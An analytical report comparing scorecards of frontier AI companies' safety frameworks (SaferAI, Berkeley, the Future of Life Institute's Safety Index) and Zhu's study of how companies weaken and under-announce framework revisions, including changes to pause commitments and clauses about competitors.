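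A related objection is that including a provision doesn't make it a good one. Naver scored 90 percent for the frequency of its tests, which it promises to run every three months or whenever a model's performance increases sixfold. But it scored zero for explaining how it would draw out a model's full abilities, and frequent tests are of little use if they miss what the model can do. OpenAI's scores are the reverse, with 90 percent for its methods of drawing out abilities and zero for frequency. Each company gets credit for half of a working test programme, although the two halves are much more useful together.

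The checklist partly addresses this problem by scoring separately whether a company has described its safeguards and whether it has shown that they are sufficient. Amazon scored 90 percent for describing its security measures but only 50 percent for evidence that they work. The 50 percent was mainly for using mathematical proofs to check critical software. But even the score for evidence is based on what the framework says about that evidence.

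#### Judgement and weights

Scoring also depends on judgement. xAI sets a limit of 1 in 20 on the restricted questions that its models may answer. That is a measure of how often a safeguard fails, yet xAI scored zero for numerical safeguard targets and 10 percent for numerical risk thresholds. Amazon scored 25 percent for numerical risk thresholds with a threshold of "material uplift", which trials could measure but for which it gave no figure. xAI may have chosen its number poorly, but another scorer could have given it considerably more credit.

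Stelling and colleagues publish the reason for each mark and the passages it rests on, so readers can check and dispute the marks. They report little serious disagreement among themselves, though a separate team might score differently from scorers who discuss their marks until they agree. The published reasons make some errors visible. In summarizing Google DeepMind's strengths, the researchers praise the company for naming three oversight councils, but elsewhere they note that the version of its framework in force no longer named them.

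With 65 criteria, a dispute over any one of them barely changes a company's total. If xAI's safeguard number had earned 50 percent, its total would have risen by about 0.4 points. Small differences between companies are less reliable. An earlier version of the study put Meta ahead of OpenAI in analysis and evaluation by 30 percent to 25, and the revised version has OpenAI ahead by 28 to 27. Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI in the total is too small to mean much, but closing the gap between Anthropic and Cohere would take a very different set of judgements.

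The weights also reflect judgement. Identification has only nine criteria and treatment has 21, but each part counts for a quarter of the total. As a result, coverage of the known risks counts for 5 percent, while the promise not to interfere with outside evaluators counts for about 0.2 percent. The criterion on pausing counts for 3.25 percent. Anthropic gave up its unilateral pause commitment in version 3 of its framework, which came out while the researchers were revising the study and was not scored. If Anthropic had received no marks for pausing and its other marks had stayed the same, its total would have fallen only from 34 percent to 33. An average across 65 criteria is therefore a poor way to detect what many people would consider the most important change the company has ever made to its framework.

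#### Whether firm commitments are always better

The low marks for discretionary wording are based on the assumption that a framework should bind the company. Stelling and colleagues recognise another view, that frameworks help companies learn about risks that nobody yet understands well. On that view, words such as "may" are sensible, and a rigid threshold could lead a company to take the wrong precautions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors carry on with weaker safeguards.

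Stelling and colleagues do not choose between the two views, and say only that current frameworks are better suited to learning than to accountability. The EU Code and California's law have made accountability harder to avoid as a purpose. A company can still argue for flexibility in a particular clause, but it can no longer treat the whole framework as a record of work in progress.

#### SaferAI's role in G42's framework

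SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which ranks third, ahead of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role at the start of their assessment of the company. Even if the scorers are entirely fair, a framework drafted with SaferAI's help is likely to contain what SaferAI looks for. This may partly explain G42's marks of 90 percent for its risk committee, external audits and security levels.

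G42 has little effect on the overall findings. Without it, the median would still be 18 percent and the peer ceiling would fall from 54 percent to about 52. But G42's own rank deserves less weight than the others. Its case also suggests that if the checklist became influential, other companies could raise their scores by writing their frameworks to match the criteria, and it would take evidence of their conduct to tell whether anything else had changed.

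### The Berkeley assessment

UC Berkeley published a second assessment of risk management in April 2026. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), it measured Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta against a different standard, a set of high-priority practices for general-purpose AI. It found that the companies followed these practices to varying degrees, and called for better documentation and stronger controls in areas including assessing risk and managing models after release.

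SaferAI's scores suggest weaknesses in the same two areas. All four companies scored below 30 percent for analysis and evaluation. For spotting new risks after release, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 10 percent or less, but Meta scored 63 percent because it plans to add new kinds of risk to its assessments as they emerge. The Berkeley researchers used a different list of practices, so their agreement modestly supports SaferAI's diagnosis. It is unclear whether they also agree on the size of the gap, because eWeek reports no Berkeley scores to compare with SaferAI's 20 percent for Google DeepMind or 34 percent for Anthropic.

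## Grades from expert panels

SaferAI and the Berkeley researchers compared companies with lists of recommended practices. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute instead gives outside experts a file of evidence on each company and asks them for letter grades. The claim that companies fall short of emerging global standards comes from this index, but the panel does not grade companies against those standards, and safety frameworks account for only a sixth of the overall grade.

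### How evidence becomes a grade

The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies. The institute chose them mainly from a public leaderboard of model performance, and made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Amazon, Microsoft and G42 have published frameworks but are not in the index.

Institute staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, test results and news reports. They also sent every company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. They then sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains.

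| Domain | Indicators | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests of companies' current models, and who checked them |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents and military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Published frameworks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure and protection for whistleblowers |
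| Information sharing | 10 | Transparency, voluntary commitments, incident reporting and lobbying |

The frameworks domain mostly covers how the text of companies' safety frameworks differs from international expectations. The risk assessment domain covers what companies do, as far as they disclose it, and the existential safety domain comes closest to covering whether their safety measures are adequate.

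For each indicator, a grading sheet sets out the evidence on the companies side by side. The four framework indicators follow SaferAI's four parts of risk management, and SaferAI shared the evidence behind its own study. On audits, for example, the sheet places the EU Code's provisions on internal assurance and Illinois's requirement for yearly independent audits next to a summary of each framework. Anthropic's entry describes a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its procedures, while Google DeepMind's records no audit function. Most entries only summarize, but some include opinions, such as the comment in Anthropic's that the review is "a positive change from previous commitments". The institute can therefore influence how reviewers see the evidence, even though it leaves the grading to them.

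Seven reviewers graded the companies, each only in the domains that matched their expertise. Reviewers gave each company one letter grade per domain and decided how much each indicator mattered, with some guidance from a written scale. For frameworks, a B means the document "covers key systemic-risk areas with defined thresholds and oversight" and has only minor gaps, while a C means it lacks clear thresholds or detail on governance. The scale uses the AI Act's term "systemic risk" but does not refer to any provision of the EU Code.

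The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domains. The Future of Life Institute published the domain scores to two decimal places in its Winter 2025 edition, so readers can check the calculation. Anthropic scored 3.18 for risk assessment, 2.43 for current harms, 2.65 for frameworks, 1.22 for existential safety, 2.82 for governance and 3.74 for information sharing:

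(3.18 + 2.43 + 2.65 + 1.22 + 2.82 + 3.74) / 6 = 2.67

This is a C+, because a B- starts at 2.7. If Anthropic's framework had earned an A, its overall score would have risen only to 2.90.

One reviewer can change a company's final letter grade. The institute required grades from at least three reviewers in each domain for the winter edition, but it gives no minimum for the summer edition. If one of three reviewers in a domain raised a company's grade from C+ to B-, the company's overall score would rise by about 0.02.

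### The Summer 2026 grades

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
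| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

OpenAI's score was 0.02 short of a C+, so a single reviewer could have changed its overall grade. The Future of Life Institute calls the grade a C+ in its prose, but its two-page summary and full table both list a C, which matches the score.

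Reviewers judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed. They credited the company for naming a Responsible Scaling Officer, commissioning outside reviews of its compliance, and having outsiders review some of its risk reports. But one reviewer thought the company's retreat from a unilateral pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Reviewers criticised OpenAI because its leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that recommends safeguards. They credited Google DeepMind for linking its thresholds to security levels from the research organisation RAND, but found "a lack of clear decision-making authority" and no audit mechanism.

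Reviewers credited Meta with "strong threat modeling", which means working out how misuse of a model could lead to harm. They considered its framework inadequate on chemical and biological risks, for which it discloses no performance thresholds. This is a serious omission, because Meta judged its flagship model, Muse Spark, to be high risk in that area before adding safeguards. xAI's framework names nobody to make decisions, give advice or carry out audits.

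The scale reserves an F for companies with no credible framework. Z.ai and Alibaba have not published one, yet both received a D-, partly because reviewers credited them for having dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek, which signed the same Chinese safety commitments as those two companies, received an F.

Anthropic's grade may also depend on which documents the reviewers read. The Responsible Scaling Policy has no thresholds for cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. But the grading sheet also summarises Anthropic's separate compliance framework, which has two tiers for each of the EU Code's four specified risks, although the tiers for manipulation are still exploratory. Anthropic states that the tiers "incorporate appropriate safety margins", but the sheet does not give the size of those margins. A study based only on the Responsible Scaling Policy would record gaps that the compliance framework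 fills, at least in outline.

The risk assessment grades are the most relevant to the EU Code's rules on testing. Reviewers thought OpenAI covered the broadest range of risks, but noted that the company had already used its model widely in-house before outsiders finished testing it. The reviewers found almost no genuinely independent review of companies' evaluations.

They also found that no company had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. Such a trial measures how much a model helps people do something dangerous. The finding may be slightly too strong, since the grading sheet lists preliminary results from a laboratory uplift trial among Google DeepMind's evidence, though that trial may have used a different model.

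### Where the "emerging standards" claim comes from

The claim dates from the Winter 2025 edition, where the Future of Life Institute listed as a key finding that companies were "below the bar set by emerging standards", such as the EU Code. In the conclusion, the institute wrote more cautiously that even the strongest performers "fall short of several important practices expected under these emerging frameworks". In the press release, Cumming strengthened this to "far short" and called the standards "global".

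The institute printed relevant provisions of the EU Code on the grading sheets and told reviewers to treat them as context, not as an official rubric. In its section on limitations, it describes this mapping as "limited and targeted" and says it did not use the Code as a comprehensive benchmark. It did not check companies against the Code clause by clause, and the edition contains no count of the provisions each company met or missed.

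The claim is based on comments from reviewers, who name four "basic requirements" that companies fail to meet. The evidence is stronger for some requirements than for others.

- **Measurable thresholds.** Reviewers found that most thresholds were vague, qualitative or unconnected to measurable risk. The Code requires measurable tiers for its four specified risks, so this is the best-supported part of the claim.
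- **Clear triggers for safeguards.** This criticism fits xAI, which did not explain what would happen if a model crossed its thresholds. It fits OpenAI less well, because its tiers do trigger safeguards, however vaguely described.
- **Independent oversight.** Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI acknowledged that they restrict what outside evaluators can publish before a model's release, and Google DeepMind pays its evaluators. Neither fact proves a breach. The Code's limit on delaying publication concerns evaluators who test a model after release, and a fee for one project does not necessarily make an evaluator financially dependent on the company.
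- **Transparent threat modelling.** The Code requires companies to model how harm could occur, but they can report much of this work privately to the AI Office. A company could therefore comply without being transparent to the public.

The claim is a reasonable expert judgement, and it agrees with the side-by-side comparisons on thresholds. However, it does not measure compliance, and it covers Meta and three Chinese companies that had not signed the Code.

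Some reviewers expect much more than the EU Code requires. In the press release, the computer scientist and panel member Stuart Russell asked for proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million, in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. The Code sets no numerical limit. The institute also says that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address existential safety, although the Code does cover loss of control. Without the existential safety domain, Anthropic's winter score would have been 2.96 instead of 2.67.

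The institute did not repeat the claim among its key findings in Summer 2026. It added laws from California, New York and Illinois to the grading sheets, and again told reviewers to use them as context and rely on their own judgement. Anthropic's B- for its framework therefore does not show how many of the Code's provisions the company meets.

The index does record participation directly. Three of its 37 indicators cover whether a company reported under the Hiroshima Process, signed the EU Code and made the Seoul commitments. All three are in the information sharing domain, so they do not directly affect the grade for frameworks.

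### Why scorecards rank Meta and Google DeepMind differently

SaferAI gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent, but the institute's panel put Meta well below Google DeepMind in both editions. AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman that evaluated what companies do to avert catastrophic risks, also put Meta well below Google DeepMind. It was last updated in September 2025.

The scorecards disagree mostly because they cover different things. SaferAI scored only the text of the frameworks. AI Lab Watch looked at companies' wider safety work, including published research, and the institute uses AI Lab Watch's research records as evidence on existential safety. The institute's panel also considered testing, harms, governance and lobbying. The institute's Winter 2025 scores are the best to compare with SaferAI's because both studies looked at companies in autumn 2025.

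| Domain, Winter 2025 | Google DeepMind | Meta | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 2.68 | 1.18 | 1.50 |
| Current harms | 2.10 | 1.33 | 0.77 |
| Safety frameworks | 2.45 | 1.62 | 0.83 |
| Existential safety | 1.15 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Governance | 1.80 | 1.28 | 0.52 |
| Information sharing | 2.28 | 0.85 | 1.43 |
| Overall | 2.08 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

Frameworks account for only about 14 percent of the difference between Google DeepMind's and Meta's grades. Risk assessment and information sharing account for half. Google DeepMind had published more about its testing than Meta, and Google had signed the EU Code and reported to the OECD. Reviewers marked Meta down for its lobbying against safety laws and for its leaders' dismissal of existential risk.

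But the panel also preferred Google DeepMind on frameworks alone, even though it used SaferAI's categories and read documents from almost the same date. Meta's narrow lead in SaferAI's ratings came mainly from analysis and evaluation, where SaferAI rewarded Meta for describing the catastrophes it wants to prevent. The panel also saw this strength, but thought Meta covered too few risks and set the trigger for safeguards too high. It praised Google DeepMind for adding manipulation and misalignment to the risks it covers, and for early-warning tests that leave a safety buffer. Coverage of known risks counts for little in SaferAI's total, but the panel could give it as much weight as it liked.

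The scorecards agree more closely at the top, where both SaferAI and the panel rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second. The panel worked partly from SaferAI's evidence, so this agreement is weaker confirmation than two fully separate studies would provide.

### Mistral's complaint about open models

Mistral came last in Summer 2026. It told Axios that the index penalises open models such as its own (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Mistral publishes its models' weights, so the businesses that use them can add their own safety controls. It also argued that open models allow independent scrutiny and prevent a handful of companies from deciding in private what is safe for everyone else.

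The complaint has some basis. One indicator asks whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once anyone can download the weights. Filters and monitoring on a company's own servers do not protect a downloaded copy either. But openness can also help a company's grade, because the institute counts the release of weights as support for outside safety research. In winter two reviewers questioned that credit, arguing that releasing the most capable models might do more harm than good.

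Openness does not explain most of Mistral's result. DeepSeek and Z.ai also release open models, and both scored higher. Mistral's overall grade would still have been an F if it had received a C for current harms, the domain that includes the indicator on removing safeguards. Mistral has not published a safety framework, although it promised one in Seoul, and the grading sheet records no mention of biological or cyber risk evaluations for its flagship model. Mistral could publish a framework and these evaluations without closing its models. Testing before release arguably matters more for open models because a company cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

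A company can also release its models' weights without being open in other respects. The *Mistral Transparency Report* by Stanford CRFM, a research centre that rates how much AI developers disclose, gives Mistral zero for explaining how it acquires training data.

### A campaigner's index

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI regulation and for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Axios points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation.

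The index also includes indicators for whether a company answered the institute's survey, whether it endorsed the institute's statement on superintelligence, and what positions it takes on safety legislation. A company could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy, even if it manages risks well.

The institute has some safeguards against bias. It selects reviewers who have relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest, leaves all grading to them, and applies the same search rules to every company. It also publishes the grading sheets and survey responses, so companies can challenge the evidence. But it keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether one reviewer was unusually harsh or whether reviewers from advocacy groups graded differently from the rest.

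A generally strict panel would affect the grades more than the rankings. If every reviewer marked all the companies half a grade too low, Anthropic would still come first and Mistral last. This bias matters more for the claim that companies fall short, because that claim depends on the level of the grades.

### Missing information and reviewers' discretion

The index depends mainly on public information. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it, and that poor safety practices are hard to distinguish from poor disclosure. The index does not grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely publish enough about it.

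The survey is meant to fill some of these gaps. Google DeepMind and Meta, for example, used it to share details of their whistleblowing arrangements. It may also widen the differences between companies' grades. The four that did not respond (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) took the bottom four places, although Alibaba finished only 0.01 behind Z.ai. Some may have lost marks for practices they did not disclose, while others may have had little to report. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, and that more than half now took part after showing little or no interest at first.

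Reviewers also disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. Some found "not much to evaluate" on governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. They differed on larger questions too. Companies get credit in the index for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, but one reviewer considered it inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention".

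The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts set their own weights and keeping grades consistent. Its written scales help with consistency, while discretion lets a reviewer treat the loss of a pause commitment as a major failing, even though it barely affects a company's total on SaferAI's checklist. Readers can't tell from the final grades whether the panel did this, since Anthropic still received the highest mark for its framework. The institute could publish the range of grades in each domain and the weights reviewers used, without naming anyone, to make this clearer.

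## Line-by-line comparison of successive versions

Anthropic received the panel's highest mark for its framework in 2026 despite retreating from its promise to pause unilaterally. A single grade can hide such a change, but comparing a framework with its earlier version reveals it because the company is then judged against what it used to promise.

The drawback of comparing successive versions is that it measures each company against its own earlier promises, so the standard differs from company to company. A firm that started with demanding promises can loosen them every year and still promise more than a firm that never revised a weak document. The comparison shows the direction of a company's changes, but does not by itself show whether the company is moving towards the Seoul commitments and the EU Code.

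The most thorough comparison is Zhu's *Silent Revision* (September 2026), which measures how often companies weaken their commitments and how often they tell readers about it.

### How the study judges a change

Zhu collected 43 framework files from the twelve companies, nine related documents, and whatever each company had published about its revisions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions from the seven companies that have revised their frameworks. For each pair, Zhu matched every commitment in the older text with its counterpart in the newer one, then looked for commitments in the newer text that had no predecessor. This produced 710 entries.

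A commitment is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, however loosely. Zhu ranks commitments by strength, from strongest to weakest:

- "must", "will", "commit to", or a plain description of what the company does;
- "intend to", "aim to" or "expect to";
- "may", "could" or "consider";
- "recommend" or "encourage".

A change is material if it moves a commitment up or down this ladder, or if it alters the commitment's scope, the threshold that triggers it, who must act, what the company discloses, or what happens as a result. Renumbering risk levels is not material, but dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is, because the company had guaranteed to cover everything on the list.

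Zhu then classifies each material change as a strengthening, weakening, removal, addition or relocation to another document. A commitment that becomes stronger in one respect and weaker in another counts as weakened.

The last step is to code how the company disclosed each change. Zhu codes a change as announced if someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. The change is partially announced if the account mentions the commitment or its general subject but not the direction, and silent if the account mentions neither the commitment nor its subject. Companies that published no account get a separate code.

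### Four examples

Anthropic's version 3.0, from February 2026, contains an announced weakening. Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally and explained why at length.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, includes a change that OpenAI left out of the twelve it listed in an appendix. Under footnote 6, a model that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from another model below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This matters because further training can bring out dangerous abilities, as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) acknowledged.

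xAI gave no account at all of its August 2025 revision. Stelling and colleagues compared it with the version from February. In February xAI had committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. In August it said only that it "may also provide" vetted testers or government agencies with unredacted versions of its publications. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately became "we may notify". The February text was a draft, which makes the retreat somewhat less serious, but xAI had published it as its answer to the Seoul commitments. Zhu found that the same revision strengthened ten commitments, weakened 17 and added seven.

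The clearest change from "will" to "may" is in Google DeepMind's framework. In version 2.0, a safety case "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models". In version 3.0, from September 2025, it "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", a two-step drop on Zhu's ladder. Stelling and colleagues list several other losses in the same revision. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function" and cut a list of the evidence it would use to monitor models after release. Its threshold for AI research used to refer to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", and now refers to acceleration from "historical rates".

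### The counts

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Silent or partially announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
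| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2026 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

Companies did not fully announce 64 percent of the 392 material changes in revisions that came with an account of what had changed, and they did not mention 30 percent at all.

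Zhu found that 75 percent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, so a company that changes an existing commitment usually loosens it. But that figure leaves out the 173 new commitments. With those included, 48 percent of about 480 changes were weakenings, and the rest were strengthened or new commitments. Neither percentage can settle whether frameworks have become weaker overall, because each change counts equally, whether it concerns a pause or the frequency of a meeting.

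Companies also failed to fully announce a larger share of weakenings (70 percent) than of strengthenings (52 percent), a difference that would rarely arise by chance. Google DeepMind fully announced none of the 23 weakenings in its two revisions. But companies left out weakenings altogether about as often as strengthenings (33 percent and 30 percent). They usually mentioned the subject of a weakened commitment but often did not make clear that the commitment had become weaker.

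Zhu considers two explanations. Changelog writers may describe only the changes they had in mind, which would explain omissions but not why the omissions favour one direction. Alternatively, organisations may publicise what they add more than what they loosen. The second explanation fits the pattern better, though Zhu does not infer intent.

Long explanations did little to prevent omissions. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words explaining version 3.0 but did not fully announce 58 of the 86 material changes. It left out, for example, the removal of a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Companies tended to leave out less when their changelogs were more itemised, but eight revisions are too few to be sure of this.

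### How reliable the coding is

A Claude model coded the 710 entries first. Zhu then checked 244 of them individually and spot-checked 45 of the others, which led to one correction. Zhu measured agreement between coders with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Repeated runs of the same model agreed closely on whether a change was material (at least 0.92) and on its direction (at least 0.90). They agreed less on whether a company had announced the change (0.76 to 0.80 where that choice arose).

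Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries. Their agreement with Zhu's codes on announcements was only about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Almost all of the disagreement was over whether a change was announced or partially announced. The finding that companies announce weakenings less fully depends on that distinction, so it is much less certain than the finding that weakenings are common.

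The 30 percent figure is also fragile, since it was 53 percent before Zhu re-examined the entries on which coders disagreed. The re-examination barely changed the 64 percent figure, which had been 67 percent, or the share of weakenings, which had been 77 percent.

Zhu acknowledges that no other person coded the changes independently. The AI models that coded them all came from Anthropic, one of the companies under study. Anthropic's version 3.0 has one of the highest shares of weakenings, so there is no obvious sign of leniency. Zhu also had no comparable documents from other industries, so it is unclear whether 64 percent is unusual. A provision can also move to a document outside the comparison. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary for the EU Code, appeared thirteen months after version 2, so Zhu did not search it for commitments that version 2 had dropped.

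### What happened to pause commitments

The Future of Life Institute grouped Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that had weakened or voided their promises to pause, but the texts differ a good deal.

#### Anthropic

In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". Version 2.0 of its policy, in October 2024, replaced that sentence with a commitment to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed safeguards that were not ready. It also allowed two executives to approve temporary measures that offered the same assurance. Zhu counts this as a silent weakening, but until February 2026 the policy still included a promise to pause training if a model's abilities called for better security than the company had in place.

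Version 3.0 removed that promise. Under Anthropic's current text, version 3.4, the company commits to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then delay until it at least matches their safety measures.

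Neither commitment covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most. Both also apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help a team design a new biological weapon but could not automate AI research would not trigger either commitment.

In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed that threshold. The company will not treat it as crossed if AI is greatly speeding up research but overall progress is constant or slowing for other reasons. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady trend might just continue. The change also narrows the circumstances in which Anthropic must delay.

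Version 3.1 added that Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases. "Consider" is near the bottom of Zhu's ladder, but the company did delay training its next model in late 2026. Amodei (2026) presented the delay as voluntary in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

#### OpenAI

Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI could deploy only models that it scored "medium" or below after adding safeguards, and could continue to develop only those that it scored "high" or below. Zhu compared this framework with version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which still requires the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches "Critical", the top tier, until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

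The commitment therefore remains, but in a looser form. The old rule required the model's remaining risk to fall to a defined level, whereas the new one lets OpenAI decide what safeguard would be sufficient, even after the model has reached the threshold.

#### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's important change was to its test for deploying a model. Version 3.0 lets the company consider how much risk its model adds relative to competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues found no such provision in version 2.0.

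Meta's change is the easiest to see. In its 2025 framework, Meta wrote of high-risk models that "we will not release the frontier AI externally". Under the April 2026 version, it will not deploy such a model "unless we have strong additional evidence that mitigations are sufficiently robust to adversarial attacks". Meta described this in its changelog as a move from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."

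Zhu codes the change as a weakening with some strengthening, which seems right. The old text also required Meta to reduce the risk to a moderate level, so it arguably allowed release after that. The new text makes the permission explicit but requires better evidence.

### Clauses about competitors

Google DeepMind is not the only company whose rules refer to its rivals. Such clauses also predate Anthropic's version 3.0.

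| Framework | What the clause allows | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Lowering required safeguards if competitors lack equivalent ones and Anthropic would add little risk | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Proceeding partly because its models add little to the risk from other companies' models | Publish an analysis of competitors and benefits; get approval from the board and an outside trust if the argument plays a major role |
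| OpenAI, version 2 | Adjusting requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully raise overall risk, and keep safeguards "at a level more protective" |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Weighing added risk relative to competitors when deciding on deployment | No stated method |
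| Meta, version 1.1 | Treating a risk as critical only if the model would "uniquely" enable the harm | None; the comparison is part of the threshold |

OpenAI's conditions are the most detailed, but critics including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute still objected to the clause when it appeared (Fortune, 2025).

The Seoul commitments make no exception for what competitors do. Each company sets its own thresholds, however, so it could try to comply by defining them in terms of the risk it adds. OpenAI's clause is the easiest to reconcile with Seoul, because OpenAI must announce any adjustment and judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise. Google DeepMind's clause is harder to assess because it states no method. Because Meta's threshold includes the word "uniquely", an otherwise intolerable risk stays below it if a rival's model is equally dangerous.

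Anthropic's current policy is the hardest to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks "in absolute terms", even if they add little to the total risk. It could therefore publicly describe a risk as high and still proceed. This candour is useful to readers, but it makes it hard to argue that the risk was below an acceptable threshold all along.

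The EU Code's rule on when to proceed has no exception for competitors' behavior either. The Code does waive its security requirements when a more capable model's weights are already public. That waiver makes sense because nobody can recall public weights, so protecting a weaker model achieves little. But a competitor with poor safeguards could still improve them, or a regulator could intervene.

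Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure themselves against each other, one company's lower standards also lower the baseline for the rest. Suppose every company may release a model that adds up to 10 percent to the risk already present. Eight successive releases at that limit would more than double the risk without any company breaking its rule. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay more protective than its rival's would slow this, but would not prevent it if the rival's safeguards kept getting worse.

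### The companies' reasons and the critics' answers

Anthropic has given the fullest defence of these changes. It mainly argues, as GovAI also notes, that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do together. If one paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on leading models. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

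Anthropic is clearly right that no company can eliminate a risk that others also create, but it does not follow that pausing alone is useless or harmful. Suppose three companies each create a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per year. If one pauses, the total falls from about 3 percent to about 2. For the pause to make the world less safe, the risk from the other two would have to rise by more than half. That could happen if the company that paused had been setting an example or producing safety research that the others used. Anthropic argues that these effects are large but does not estimate them.

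The timing of the change also invites criticism. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and that it had been able to introduce its existing safeguards alone at reasonable cost. A pause commitment places little burden on a company until it applies, so a company that drops one beforehand never shows whether it would have kept it. Anthropic answers that changing the policy before reaching the higher levels was more honest than defining those levels so loosely that compliance would be easy.

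Anthropic also argues that the early rules proved unworkable. It had expected to be able to tell when a model crossed a threshold. But by 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer use them to show that the risk was low, and passing was not enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Some of the planned safeguards also appeared to be more than any single company could achieve alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

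Uncertain results are a good reason to doubt that thresholds can work as precise triggers, but a weaker reason to abandon the pause, because Anthropic had dealt with them by adding the safeguards as a precaution. The uncertainty mainly damaged Anthropic's hope that clear results would persuade governments and competitors to act too. The RAND finding is a stronger reason to abandon the pause, since a pause that depends on something currently impossible could last indefinitely. Some critics would accept that outcome, but Anthropic would not if its competitors carried on.

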